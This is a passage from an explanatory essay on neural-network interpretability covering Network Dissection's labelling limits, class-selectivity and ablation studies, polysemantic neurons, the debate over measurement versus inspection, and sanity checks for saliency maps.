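A high-low frequency detector would probably do badly on this test because Broden has no label for fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. The neuron's active region would lie along the boundary between the two. The program would leave this understandable neuron out of the count unless the region happened to overlap with some texture or object by more than 0.04, in which case it would count the neuron under the wrong name.

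Curve detectors have a similar problem. Broden has no labels for curves at particular orientations, and its makers deliberately merged labels that differed only in position, such as "left" and "top". A similar mismatch occurred in AlexNet, where the program labelled one neuron "crosswalk" that people had described as responding to horizontal lines. Zhou and colleagues noted that Broden also lacks a label for the corner of a room, and that a neuron for something very specific, such as the leg of a wooden stool, might score too low on "chair" to count as a match.

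The opposite problem is that a polysemantic neuron can easily pass. In the table below, a neuron has an active region of 600 pixels, divided equally among several unrelated concepts, including cats. Cats cover 1,000 pixels in total.

| Number of meanings | Active pixels on cats | IoU with "cat" | Counts as a cat detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 2 | 300 | 0.23 | Yes |
| 8 | 75 | 0.05 | Yes |
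| 10 | 60 | 0.04 (just under) | No |

A neuron with eight unrelated meanings could therefore add as much to the layer's score as a neuron that responds only to cats. Network Dissection would probably label neuron 4e:55 as a cat detector or a car detector, and the count would not show its other meanings.

### Twenty-five bus detectors

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined neurons that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They used 100 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Three of those classes are kinds of bus, so 300 of the 100,000 photographs were of buses.

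In layer 4e of GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet, 25 neurons had the bus label. The one with the highest IoU, 0.11, fired for 99% of the buses and 82% of everything else. None of the 100 photographs that activated it most strongly was of a bus. Another of the 25 had 58 buses among its top 100, the most of any, but its IoU was only 0.08. Gale and colleagues concluded that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

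That conclusion depends on how strictly we define a detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes an aeroplane neuron in a VGG network trained only on scenes. Its IoU was just 0.09, but a threshold on its activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to aeroplanes and to everything else, so guessing would score 50%.

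These results can be reconciled. If the threshold correctly classifies 85.6% of aeroplanes and 85.6% of other images, then in a set of 200 aeroplanes and 99,800 other photographs, 171 aeroplanes and about 14,400 other images will exceed it. The neuron carries a lot of information about aeroplanes, yet about 99% of the images above the threshold show something else. Such neurons can also matter to the network. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that removing a single neuron can badly damage the recognition of particular classes. Gale and colleagues accept that the meaning of "object detector" is a matter of terminology, but the count is flawed because it puts this neuron in the same category as a nearly perfect detector.

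IoU is a reasonable measure. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 ways of scoring a neuron's label. Oikarinen and colleagues argued that a correct label's score should fall if one randomly removes half of the places where the concept is marked, or doubles their number by marking others at random. IoU was one of only five measures that passed both tests. But on neurons whose meaning was already known, correlation picked out the right labels more reliably, scoring 0.88 against 0.81 for IoU on a scale where 1 is perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to the threshold, which reduces every activation to "active" or "inactive" and discards the rest of the information. The 0.04 cut-off also discards information, because it reduces each IoU score to "match" or "no match".

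Even a high IoU does not show that people can understand a neuron. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) object that Network Dissection treats alignment with a concept as interpretability, and they test people's understanding directly. The crowd workers' verdicts support the objection, since even in AlexNet's best layer they rejected 29% of the program's labels for neurons that people could interpret.

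### Beyond a fixed list of labels

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described neurons with formulas that combine Broden's labels using AND, OR and NOT. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten terms, including baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluding football fields, raised this to 0.17 and suggested that the neuron responds to sports grounds in general. Across the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Some increase was to be expected, since a search that allows longer formulas still includes every single label.

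Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons and their formulas by hand, and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic. One formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", looked like nonsense until they saw from the images that the neuron detected vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so although the program had found the right images, a person had to identify what they had in common.

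*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extended the formulas to cover weaker activations as well as the strongest ones. The usual search keeps only a few promising formulas at each step and can miss the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduced a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula.

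*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) replaced the fixed list of concepts with MILAN, a model that writes a short description of the images that most activate a neuron. For one neuron that a person had described as "noses", MILAN wrote "dog noses". It learned from descriptions written by people, so it still depends on a specially collected dataset.

In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) avoided this by using CLIP, an existing model that scores how well any piece of text fits any image. Their method compares a neuron's activations over a set of images with CLIP's scores for each candidate word. The list of candidates can be any length, and they usually used 20,000 common English words. To test the method, they labelled the output neurons of a scene classifier, whose correct labels are the class names. When both methods used Broden's concepts, CLIP-Dissect labelled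 58% of the neurons correctly and Network Dissection 44%. CLIP-Dissect needed no pixel labels and took four minutes to label five layers of a ResNet.

By 2026, researchers were using general-purpose models for more of the labeling. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a concept and an image generator draws it. A neuron's activations on these images then guide the next proposal. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives vision-language models contrasting examples to help them write more precise labels for both SAE features and ordinary neurons.

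Open vocabularies remove the problem of the missing label, but polysemantic neurons are still hard to label. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, pictures of cats will activate it strongly, and "cat" will look like a good label. Oikarinen and colleagues found that evaluations based on generated images favour labels that are too narrow in this way. Zaigrajew and colleagues record every concept their program has tried, so that a researcher can look for other concepts that activate the neuron.

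## Class selectivity: does a neuron's score predict its importance?

Network Dissection scores how well a neuron matches a concept, but a neuron could match a concept perfectly and still have no effect on the network's output. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether clear neurons are also important. They scored each neuron in three image classifiers for how strongly it favours one class, then removed neurons one at a time and measured how much performance fell. Removing high-scoring neurons did no more harm than removing others. If that holds generally, researchers who study the clearest neurons may be missing the most important ones.

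### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues adapted their score, the *class selectivity index*, from neuroscience. It starts from the neuron's average activation for each class of test images. (In a convolutional network, the program first averages over all positions in the image.) If μ_max is the highest of these class averages and μ_rest is the mean over all the other classes, then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

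A neuron with the same average activation for every class scores 0, and a neuron that is active for only one class scores 1. Here are three made-up neurons in a network with ten classes, five of which are animals.

| Average activation | μ_max | μ_rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for cats, 1 for each other class | 9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 9 for cats and 9 for lorries, 0 for the other eight | 9 | 1 | 0.8 |
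| 9 for each of the five animals, 0 for the rest | 9 | 4 | 0.38 |

The second neuron is polysemantic, yet it gets the same score as the first. The third detects only animals, yet its score is less than half as high. Morcos and colleagues knew that the index is too low for neurons with information about many classes, so they repeated their experiments with *mutual information*, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the class, and got similar results.

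Class averages also hide how a neuron's responses vary within a class. With 1,000 classes of 100 images each, a neuron might output 9 for every image of one class, 9 for one in nine of all the other images, and 0 otherwise. Its averages are 9 and 1, so it scores 0.8 again, but 11,100 images from other classes activate it as strongly as the 100 from its top class. Gale and colleagues found that a selectivity score based on class averages was misleadingly high in AlexNet. The most selective neurons did not respond to many images of their class, responded to many images of other classes, or both.

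### Removing neurons one at a time

The three networks were a small one trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. Morcos and colleagues set one neuron's activation to zero, measured how much the network's error on test images changed, and restored the neuron before testing the next.

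They compared selectivity with damage using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.095 on MNIST, where the network could lose many highly selective neurons with hardly any effect. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, too, selective neurons were no more important than less selective ones.

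The negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came almost entirely from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. Pooling the layers would also produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any single layer, because selectivity rose with depth while removing a neuron did more damage in early layers than in late ones. The result is good evidence that selectivity does not predict importance, but weaker evidence that selective neurons are less important.

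Morcos and colleagues nevertheless suggested that highly selective neurons might harm a network. One reason was that batch normalisation, which usually improves networks, lowered the selectivity of individual neurons and raised their mutual information with the class. They warned that methods that study highly selective neurons, or that find the ideal input for one neuron, could mislead. Feature visualization would be one such method.

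The same experiments also produced an aggregate measure that worked well. Morcos and colleagues removed neurons in random order, plotted the accuracy, and used the area under the curve to measure how well a network withstands the loss. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks with 96 different training settings, the area had a correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When the researchers used it to choose from random groups of 48 settings, they picked one of the ten best 98% of the time, but the very best only 13% of the time. The area is useful for assessing a whole network, but it doesn't show which neurons matter.

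### Average damage and damage to each class

Bolei Zhou and David Bau, who had worked on Network Dissection, suspected that measuring only the overall error missed effects on individual classes. With two co-authors, they repeated the ablations on AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet and recorded the accuracy for each class.

When each class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. If accuracy on one of 1,000 classes falls by 50 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by 50/1,000, or 0.05 points, which someone looking only at the average could miss.

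Zhou and colleagues found neurons whose removal greatly lowered accuracy on some classes but barely changed overall accuracy. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a neuron that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed, but none lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

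These figures need a control because they report the worst-hit of 365 classes. Each class had only 200 test images, so removing even a neuron with no special role would probably lower some class's accuracy by a few points by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore rotated the axes at random, much as in Network Dissection, and removed random directions instead of neurons. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed neurons. Chance also doesn't easily explain which classes were damaged, since the waterfall neuron mattered for fountains and hot springs as well.

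Removing small groups of neurons did more damage. Removing the five most important neurons for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random groups had a negligible effect. Bau and colleagues later removed the 20 most important neurons for each class from a layer of 512 in their VGG scene network, and average accuracy for that class fell to 53.0%, close to guessing. For ski resorts, they also kept only the 20 most important neurons and removed the other 492. Accuracy on ski resorts fell by just 3.7 points, to 77.7%, while accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%.

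So individual neurons can matter a great deal to particular classes, but that doesn't show that the selectivity index identifies them. Zhou and colleagues agreed that selectivity is a poor guide to overall damage, but found that more selective neurons did more damage to their worst-hit class. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, replied that this correlation was significant but fairly weak, at about 0.22 in size. Squared, that means selectivity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how neurons rank by this damage. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

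The index did better at predicting which class a neuron helps. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the neurons of three copies of AlexNet and tested it on two more. From a neuron's selectivity for every class, the classifier correctly predicted which class would be hurt most by removing the neuron 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. That is impressive for such a crude score, but the prediction was still wrong for most neurons.

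### Neurons that cover for each other

Removing one neuron at a time can miss important neurons. If two neurons carry the same information and the network needs only one of them, removing either one alone has no effect, so both look unimportant.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found an extreme case in language models. They added noise to a model's input, ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed, and set the top ones to zero, adding one more each time, until the model broke down. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, broke down after four. They then tested every combination of those four neurons. The table gives the model's *perplexity*, which measures how badly it predicts text. At a perplexity of 18, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 18 equally likely words.

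| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one of the four | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | about 1.6 million |

A study that removed neurons one at a time would have classed all four as unimportant. They may not be typical, because most of the critical neurons Qin and colleagues found are in the step where a multi-layer perceptron writes its result back to the model's running list of numbers. But any study that removes neurons one at a time could make the same mistake, and testing every combination is impossible in a large network, since even 100 neurons can form almost four million groups of four.

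### Training for more or less selectivity

Ablation has a second limitation, which better choices of neurons would not fix. It removes a neuron that the rest of the network learned to work with throughout training, so a drop in performance shows only that this network relies on that neuron. A network trained without such a neuron might have learned another solution and performed just as well.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. Training normally reduces only the network's error, measured by a number called the *loss*. Leavitt and Morcos added a term for selectivity:

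loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

They averaged the index over the neurons in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer, which has to be selective for classes. The extra term in the loss is called a *regulariser*, and α sets its strength. If α is −1 and the average selectivity is 0.35, the term adds 0.35 to the loss, and training can reduce the loss by making neurons less selective. A positive α rewards selectivity.

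They trained 20 networks for each setting. The table shows results for an 18-layer ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No significant change from ordinary training |
| +5 | Above 0.35 | About 25% |

A moderate penalty on selectivity improved accuracy by two percentage points. Penalties stronger than −3.5 increasingly hurt accuracy, and rewarding selectivity lowered it even at the weakest setting. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity about 2.5-fold without affecting accuracy, and 20-fold while losing about two points. A VGG network lost about one point when they reduced its selectivity tenfold.

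The penalty applies to single neurons, which leaves the network an easy way round it. A rotation of the axes, as in the Network Dissection experiment, would make single neurons less selective but keep the selective directions. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways:

- They compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, a method whose result does not change when the axes rotate. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, so the penalty had done more than rotate the axes.
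- They searched each layer for the directions with the highest class selectivity. On average, even these became less selective as the penalty grew.

The second check has an exception in the last two convolutional layers, where the most selective directions stayed about equally selective whatever the penalty. In these layers near the output, the networks seem to have kept directions that separate the classes, even when single neurons no longer separated them. This limits what can be concluded about directions from the experiment, but doesn't undermine the finding about neurons.

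Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity in single neurons is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. This is compatible with an AlexNet relying on its bed neuron to recognise youth hostels, since another network could recognise them without such a neuron. The accuracies in the table are also averages over 200 classes, so a gain of two points could include losses for some classes.

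### The first pass through the data

If networks can do without class-selective neurons, it is odd that ordinary training keeps producing them. To find out why, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in a 50-layer ResNet as it trained on ImageNet for 90 *epochs*, or passes through the training images.

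Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. In the early and middle parts of the network it fell quickly over the next few epochs and then levelled off, while in the last part it stayed high. Removing the most selective neurons from the early and middle parts hurt accuracy more in the first epochs than later, though one of the three blocks of layers showed this less clearly. At the end of training, removing random neurons from these parts hurt accuracy more than removing the most selective ones. In the last part, the selective neurons mattered more throughout training.

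Ranadive and colleagues then applied a strong penalty, with α at −20, to the early and middle parts of training. Networks penalised from the very start ended up significantly less accurate, but those penalised from epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 did almost as well as ordinary ones. Class-selective neurons therefore seem to make their contribution during the first epoch. Extra selectivity in the early epochs didn't help.

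On this account, many of the selective neurons in a trained network are left over from early training. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that the network starts out behaving almost like a single linear layer, so early layers learn crude shortcuts for telling the classes apart and later layers use them. Consistent with this, they found that early and late layers represented images more similarly at the start of training than later on, but they say the mechanism is still unknown.

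With α at −1, suppressing selectivity from the start made little difference, and the harm became clear only with much stronger penalties. With α at −20, an average selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, which is close to the classification loss of about 6.9 for a network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes. A term that large could disrupt the first epoch whatever it penalised. The same penalty does little harm from epoch 1 onwards, which counts against this explanation, but a network that has already learned something may be harder to disrupt. Testing an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would help to settle whether the harm comes from suppressing selectivity or from the size of the penalty.

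### Ablation in newer models

Language models don't sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, so researchers instead compare how much removing neurons hurts performance on different subjects or tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. For each domain, the experiment removed the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the model's answers there. Accuracy in a domain always fell further when the model lost that domain's neurons than when it lost another domain's.

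The result held for three kinds of ablation: setting the neurons to zero, setting them to their average, and replacing their activations with those from an alternative input. The choice of method can change the amount of damage. In the CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues had found that setting neurons to their average was more harmful than setting them to zero. Both methods can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, which may cause some of the damage. Using activations from a real alternative input avoids this problem.

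Averages can also hide important neurons in language models. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) switched off just 28 neurons in a language model. Performance barely changed when these were the neurons with the highest average impact over all inputs, but it fell by 17.8% when they were the ones whose impact differed most between a particular task and random text. Both this study and the Qwen one selected neurons by their effect on the model. The class selectivity index uses only activations, which makes prediction much harder, so this result doesn't show that the index predicts importance.

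Smaller or more specialised models have given some clean results. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) tested a Sudoku-solving model on 1,000 boards where two different cells each had only one possible digit. Ablating the neuron or neurons for one of these placements lowered that placement's probability by 0.59 on average and hardly affected the other's. The second cell is a good control because general damage would have affected both. In an audio model, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that removing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected genre classification, while removing random neurons did not.

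Researchers have also tested whether the size of a neuron's weights predicts its importance, since engineers often use weight size to decide what to remove when they shrink a network. Zhou and colleagues found that it predicted both overall and per-class damage, making it a better guide than selectivity, though still an incomplete one. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identifies a small set of "keystone" neurons whose removal makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct collapse. Removing the same number of neurons with large weights hurt the model without causing a complete collapse, and random removal had to reach nearly 10% of all neurons to cause one. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) tested individual weights instead of whole neurons. The largest weights mattered most individually, but the many smaller ones were important collectively.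 In the larger networks, the effect of removing one weight was close to noise.

### Back to curve detectors

A neuron can be selective for a feature without being selective for a class, so the work on class selectivity does not necessarily undermine studies like the Clarity team's work on InceptionV1. A curve detector, for example, responds to curves, which turn up in pictures of clocks, cups, wheels and much else. If a curve neuron averages 3 for clocks and 2 for the other classes, its class selectivity is (3 − 2)/(3 + 2), or 0.2, even if only real curves activate it. It would therefore count as one of the unselective neurons that Morcos and colleagues found to be at least as important as the others.

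The penalty on class selectivity would not remove curve detectors either, because a neuron that responds equally to curves in every class already scores 0. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had not measured feature selectivity and that it was unclear whether their results would apply to it. The nearest evidence, a 2018 study by Jumpei Ukita cited by Leavitt and Morcos, suggests that they might not. In that study, removing neurons with a strong preference for one orientation hurt accuracy more than removing neurons with a weak preference. Orientation is much simpler than class and much closer to what a curve detector responds to.

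Some newer evidence comes from neurons that recur in separately trained models, as curve detectors do. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran the same inputs through pairs of models and looked for neurons that were each other's closest match. Larger models had more of these shared neurons, but they made up a smaller fraction of all neurons. At a typical rate from the study, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones. The shared neurons also became more selective as models grew, by measures that do not depend on image classes. One picked out JavaScript almost perfectly from code in several languages. When Dravid and colleagues removed the shared neurons as a group, performance dropped sharply.

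The ablation studies do undermine the inference that a curve detector must matter because its meaning is clear. *Curve Detectors* gives good reasons to believe that 3b:379 detects curves, and the handmade neurons in *Curve Circuits* support the account of how it does so. Neither kind of evidence measures how much accuracy InceptionV1 would lose without 3b:379. Removing that neuron alone might have little effect, since its neighbours respond to overlapping ranges of orientation and could partly compensate for its loss. A fairer test would remove all ten curve detectors in the layer together and compare the damage to each class with the damage from removing ten other neurons from the layer.

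## What counts as rigorous evidence: the arguments on each side

The ablation experiments distinguished what a neuron responds to from whether the network depends on it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, treated confusing the two as one symptom of a wider problem. They argued that interpretability researchers build too much on intuition and test too little of it. They criticised *Zoom In*, among other work. Chris Olah makes the case for close inspection in that essay and, with Adam Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*.

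### The case for measurement

Intuitions about simple systems can fail badly in a system with thousands of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of the bell curve. With one variable, about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the centre. As independent variables are added, the typical distance from the centre grows with the square root of their number. With 100 variables, nearly every point lies about 10 standard deviations out, so the points form a thin shell, like a soap bubble, rather than the central heap one would naturally picture.

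Suppose a neuron responds to visual static, in which every pixel varies at random around grey. Plain grey is at the centre of this distribution, where probability density is highest, even though almost no real static looks like it. Feature visualization, which searches for the neuron's ideal input, could therefore produce a grey square. Leavitt and Morcos credit this example to the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár.

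Critics of inspecting features one by one mostly worry about the person doing the inspecting. A vivid picture can make people feel that they understand a network even if the picture misrepresents it. Researchers can unintentionally choose flattering examples and read their own expectations into ambiguous ones. Nobody can look at enough pictures to cover all the models, images and training settings that matter. And if nobody can quantify a claim, there may be no result that would contradict it.

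One of their examples is a neuron that Alec Radford and colleagues found in a language model in 2017. It tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and many people found the result striking. Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest ablated the neuron and found that the network could detect sentiment almost as well without it. However, Dalvi and colleagues found in 2019 that ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones.

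### Making a vague claim testable

To show what they want instead, Leavitt and Morcos take one vague hypothesis and improve it in stages. The table paraphrases the four versions.

| Version | Hypothesis | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Networks are built on feature-selective neurons | A clear meaning, so no result could refute it |
| Weak | If feature selectivity matters, researchers should find feature-selective neurons | A baseline for how many would exist by chance, and any link to what the network does |
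| Average | If the best accuracy requires feature selectivity, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy | A prediction about which images should suffer, and a rival explanation |
| Strong | Ablating curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a curve-selective direction should do more damage than removing single neurons | |

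The weaker claim, that networks contain some meaningful neurons beyond edge detectors, deserves some credit. Leavitt and Morcos say that showing something exists is usually a weak result unless there was good reason to doubt it, and in 2020 many researchers doubted that such neurons existed.

The strong version uses curves as its example, so it is easy to compare with the curve-detector study. *Curve Detectors* claims that curves themselves cause the neurons to fire, that the neurons respond to a wide variety of curves, that they have no significant second function, and that together they cover every orientation. These claims are specific enough to be proved wrong, and the last one partly was, since the family has gaps. But they all concern what the neurons detect, so they don't test the strong hypothesis, which is about what the network loses without those neurons. The paper reports no measurement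 of accuracy after ablation. The team came closer to testing this with the dog-head circuit, where it checked which animals the model misclassified after an ablation.

Testing the strong hypothesis also requires removing a direction. Suppose the direction is 0.6 × neuron A + 0.8 × neuron B, and the neurons' activations are 5 and 0. The activation along the direction is 3. Removing it means subtracting 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 from A and 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 from B, which leaves 3.2 and −2.4. The activation along the direction is now zero, as intended, but a neuron with a ReLU never outputs −2.4, and that alone might cause some damage. The curve features Gorton found would be obvious candidates for this test. Gorton measured what they respond to but did not remove them.

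Even a clear fall in accuracy would not be conclusive. Each neuron is also a direction, so a search through all directions will nearly always find one that is at least as damaging to ablate as any single neuron. A fair comparison would need a control, such as random directions. Leavitt and Morcos also present the experiment as a test of whether selectivity is *necessary*, although they argue in the same paper that ablation cannot show this. A fall in accuracy would show that InceptionV1 relies on its curve detectors, but other good classifiers might not need curve detectors.

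### The case for inspection

*Zoom In* observes that researchers tend to borrow their standards of evidence from neighbouring fields. Those trained in deep learning want benchmarks, and those trained in human-computer interaction want user studies. Such standards often measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues proposed using the standards of natural science instead, which means making claims about a particular network and testing whether they are true.

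True claims about a whole network are hard to find and even to formulate. A small circuit is more manageable, because anyone who understands it should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. The made-up rainbow detector described earlier does not fire for a fragment that covers two points of the arc, because 2 − 2 = 0. If someone raises the bias from −2 to −1, the same fragment should give 2 − 1 = 1 and the neuron should fire; if it doesn't, the explanation is wrong. Such claims are narrow, but Olah and colleagues hope that, with enough effort, researchers can break claims about the whole model down into claims about circuits.

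They expected the objection that this work is too qualitative to be scientific, and answered that the discovery of cells was qualitative too. Microscopes had existed for about fifty years with little effect on science when Robert Hooke published his drawings of what he had seen through one.

Olah and Jermyn argue that rigour in a young field often requires more inspection and less measurement. They object to papers that define a number, assert that it tracks some interesting property, and measure it with great care. Error bars show how precise the measurement is, but they can't show that the number tracks the property. They include their own team in this criticism, because good summary statistics for the tanh penalty, a method of training sparse autoencoders, misled the team until someone inspected the features.

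Their other main argument is that a single number works best for choosing between explanations that people have already thought of. A gravitational-wave experiment can test general relativity against a rival theory because physicists have narrowed down the possibilities. A nineteenth-century physicist could have compared every available theory of why the Sun shines and still missed the right one, because nobody knew about nuclear physics. High-low frequency detectors are a smaller example. Network Dissection had no label for what they detect, and people worked it out by looking.

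Olah and Jermyn suspect that researchers use summary numbers partly out of habit. The most common graphs need a single number for each point, and a paper that presents its data in a familiar form is easy to defend. Showing richer data usually requires building a special display.

### Four datasets with the same summary

Olah and Jermyn use *Anscombe's quartet* to illustrate how much a summary can hide. The statistician Francis Anscombe published these four datasets of eleven points each in 1973. In all four, x averages 9, y averages 7.5, the correlation is 0.82 and the best-fitting straight line is y = 3 + 0.5x.

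| Dataset | What a graph shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Points scattered around a rising line |
| 2 | A smooth arch |
| 3 | Ten points almost exactly on a line, and one far above it |
| 4 | Ten points at x = 8, and one at x = 19 |

The line describes only dataset 1 well. Without its outlier, dataset 3 would have a correlation of almost exactly 1. Dataset 4 would have no trend without the point at x = 19, because all its other points have the same x.

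Other statistics could distinguish these datasets. A measure of curvature would identify the arch, and a count of distinct x values would identify dataset 4. But someone has to know which statistics to compute, and the quickest way to find out is to graph the data.

### The signal of structure

Researchers who rely on what they see still need to rule out luck. A significance test does this for a hypothesis chosen in advance. For patterns that nobody predicted, Olah and Jermyn propose an informal test, the *signal of structure*. If a pattern is so detailed that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced it, it must reflect something in the object, even if nobody understands it yet. A flawed microscope might add a flare to the image, but it would not add the rows of cells that Hooke saw. They argue that his cells would have been a real discovery even if he had picked them from hundreds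 of dull specimens.

They say the same of the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1. A rough calculation helps show when cherry-picking matters. Suppose the nine largest weights in a 5 by 5 grid lie exactly along a curve. There are about two million ways to choose nine positions out of 25, so a random grid has about a one in two million chance of matching one particular curve. Someone who looked through 10,000 random grids would expect 0.005 matches. But if any of 1,000 different arrangements would have looked meaningful, the expected number rises to about 5, and one striking grid could easily be luck. The real weights are more convincing because the pattern appears in many grids and rotates with the orientation of the neurons.

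The test only shows that there is something to explain, so people could still disagree about what the curve weights mean. The test also fails if the pattern could have come from somewhere else, which is a risk whenever a picture depends on both a network and an image. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps, which Leavitt and Morcos also use.

### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* is meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision, such as a cat's ears. The simplest version shows the *gradient*, which measures how strongly the score for a class responds to a small change in each pixel. If the score is 3 times the first pixel minus 2 times the second, the gradient is 3 for the first and −2 for the second. Other methods modify the gradient to get a clearer picture. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative gradients at every ReLU as it works back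 through the network. *Gradient × input* multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They made two comparisons:

- They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back, and compared the map at each stage with the original. For Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, this took 17 stages.
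- They trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps hardly changed in the first comparison, even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained network. The maps seemed convincing because a person would expect a bird classifier to use the outline of a bird.

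With gradient × input, the bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation. The maps were also alike by two standard measures of image similarity, and by rank correlation when Adebayo and colleagues ignored whether each value was positive or negative. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The same happened with *integrated gradients*, a related method.

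A made-up six-pixel image shows how this can happen. The first two pixels are black background, and the other four form a white stroke.

| Pixel value | Gradient, trained network | Map, trained network | Gradient, random network | Map, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
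| 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The rank correlation between the two maps is 0 with the signs and 0.53 without them. Black pixels always get a value of zero, so the stroke stands out in both maps whatever the network has learned.

Leavitt and Morcos use this study to argue for quantitative methods, but three of the measures were as misleading as the pictures. For guided backpropagation, looking at the maps from the trained and random networks side by side would have been enough to reveal the problem. Having a random network as a control mattered more than whether researchers looked at the maps or measured them. Researchers have since used the same control to test explanations of language models.

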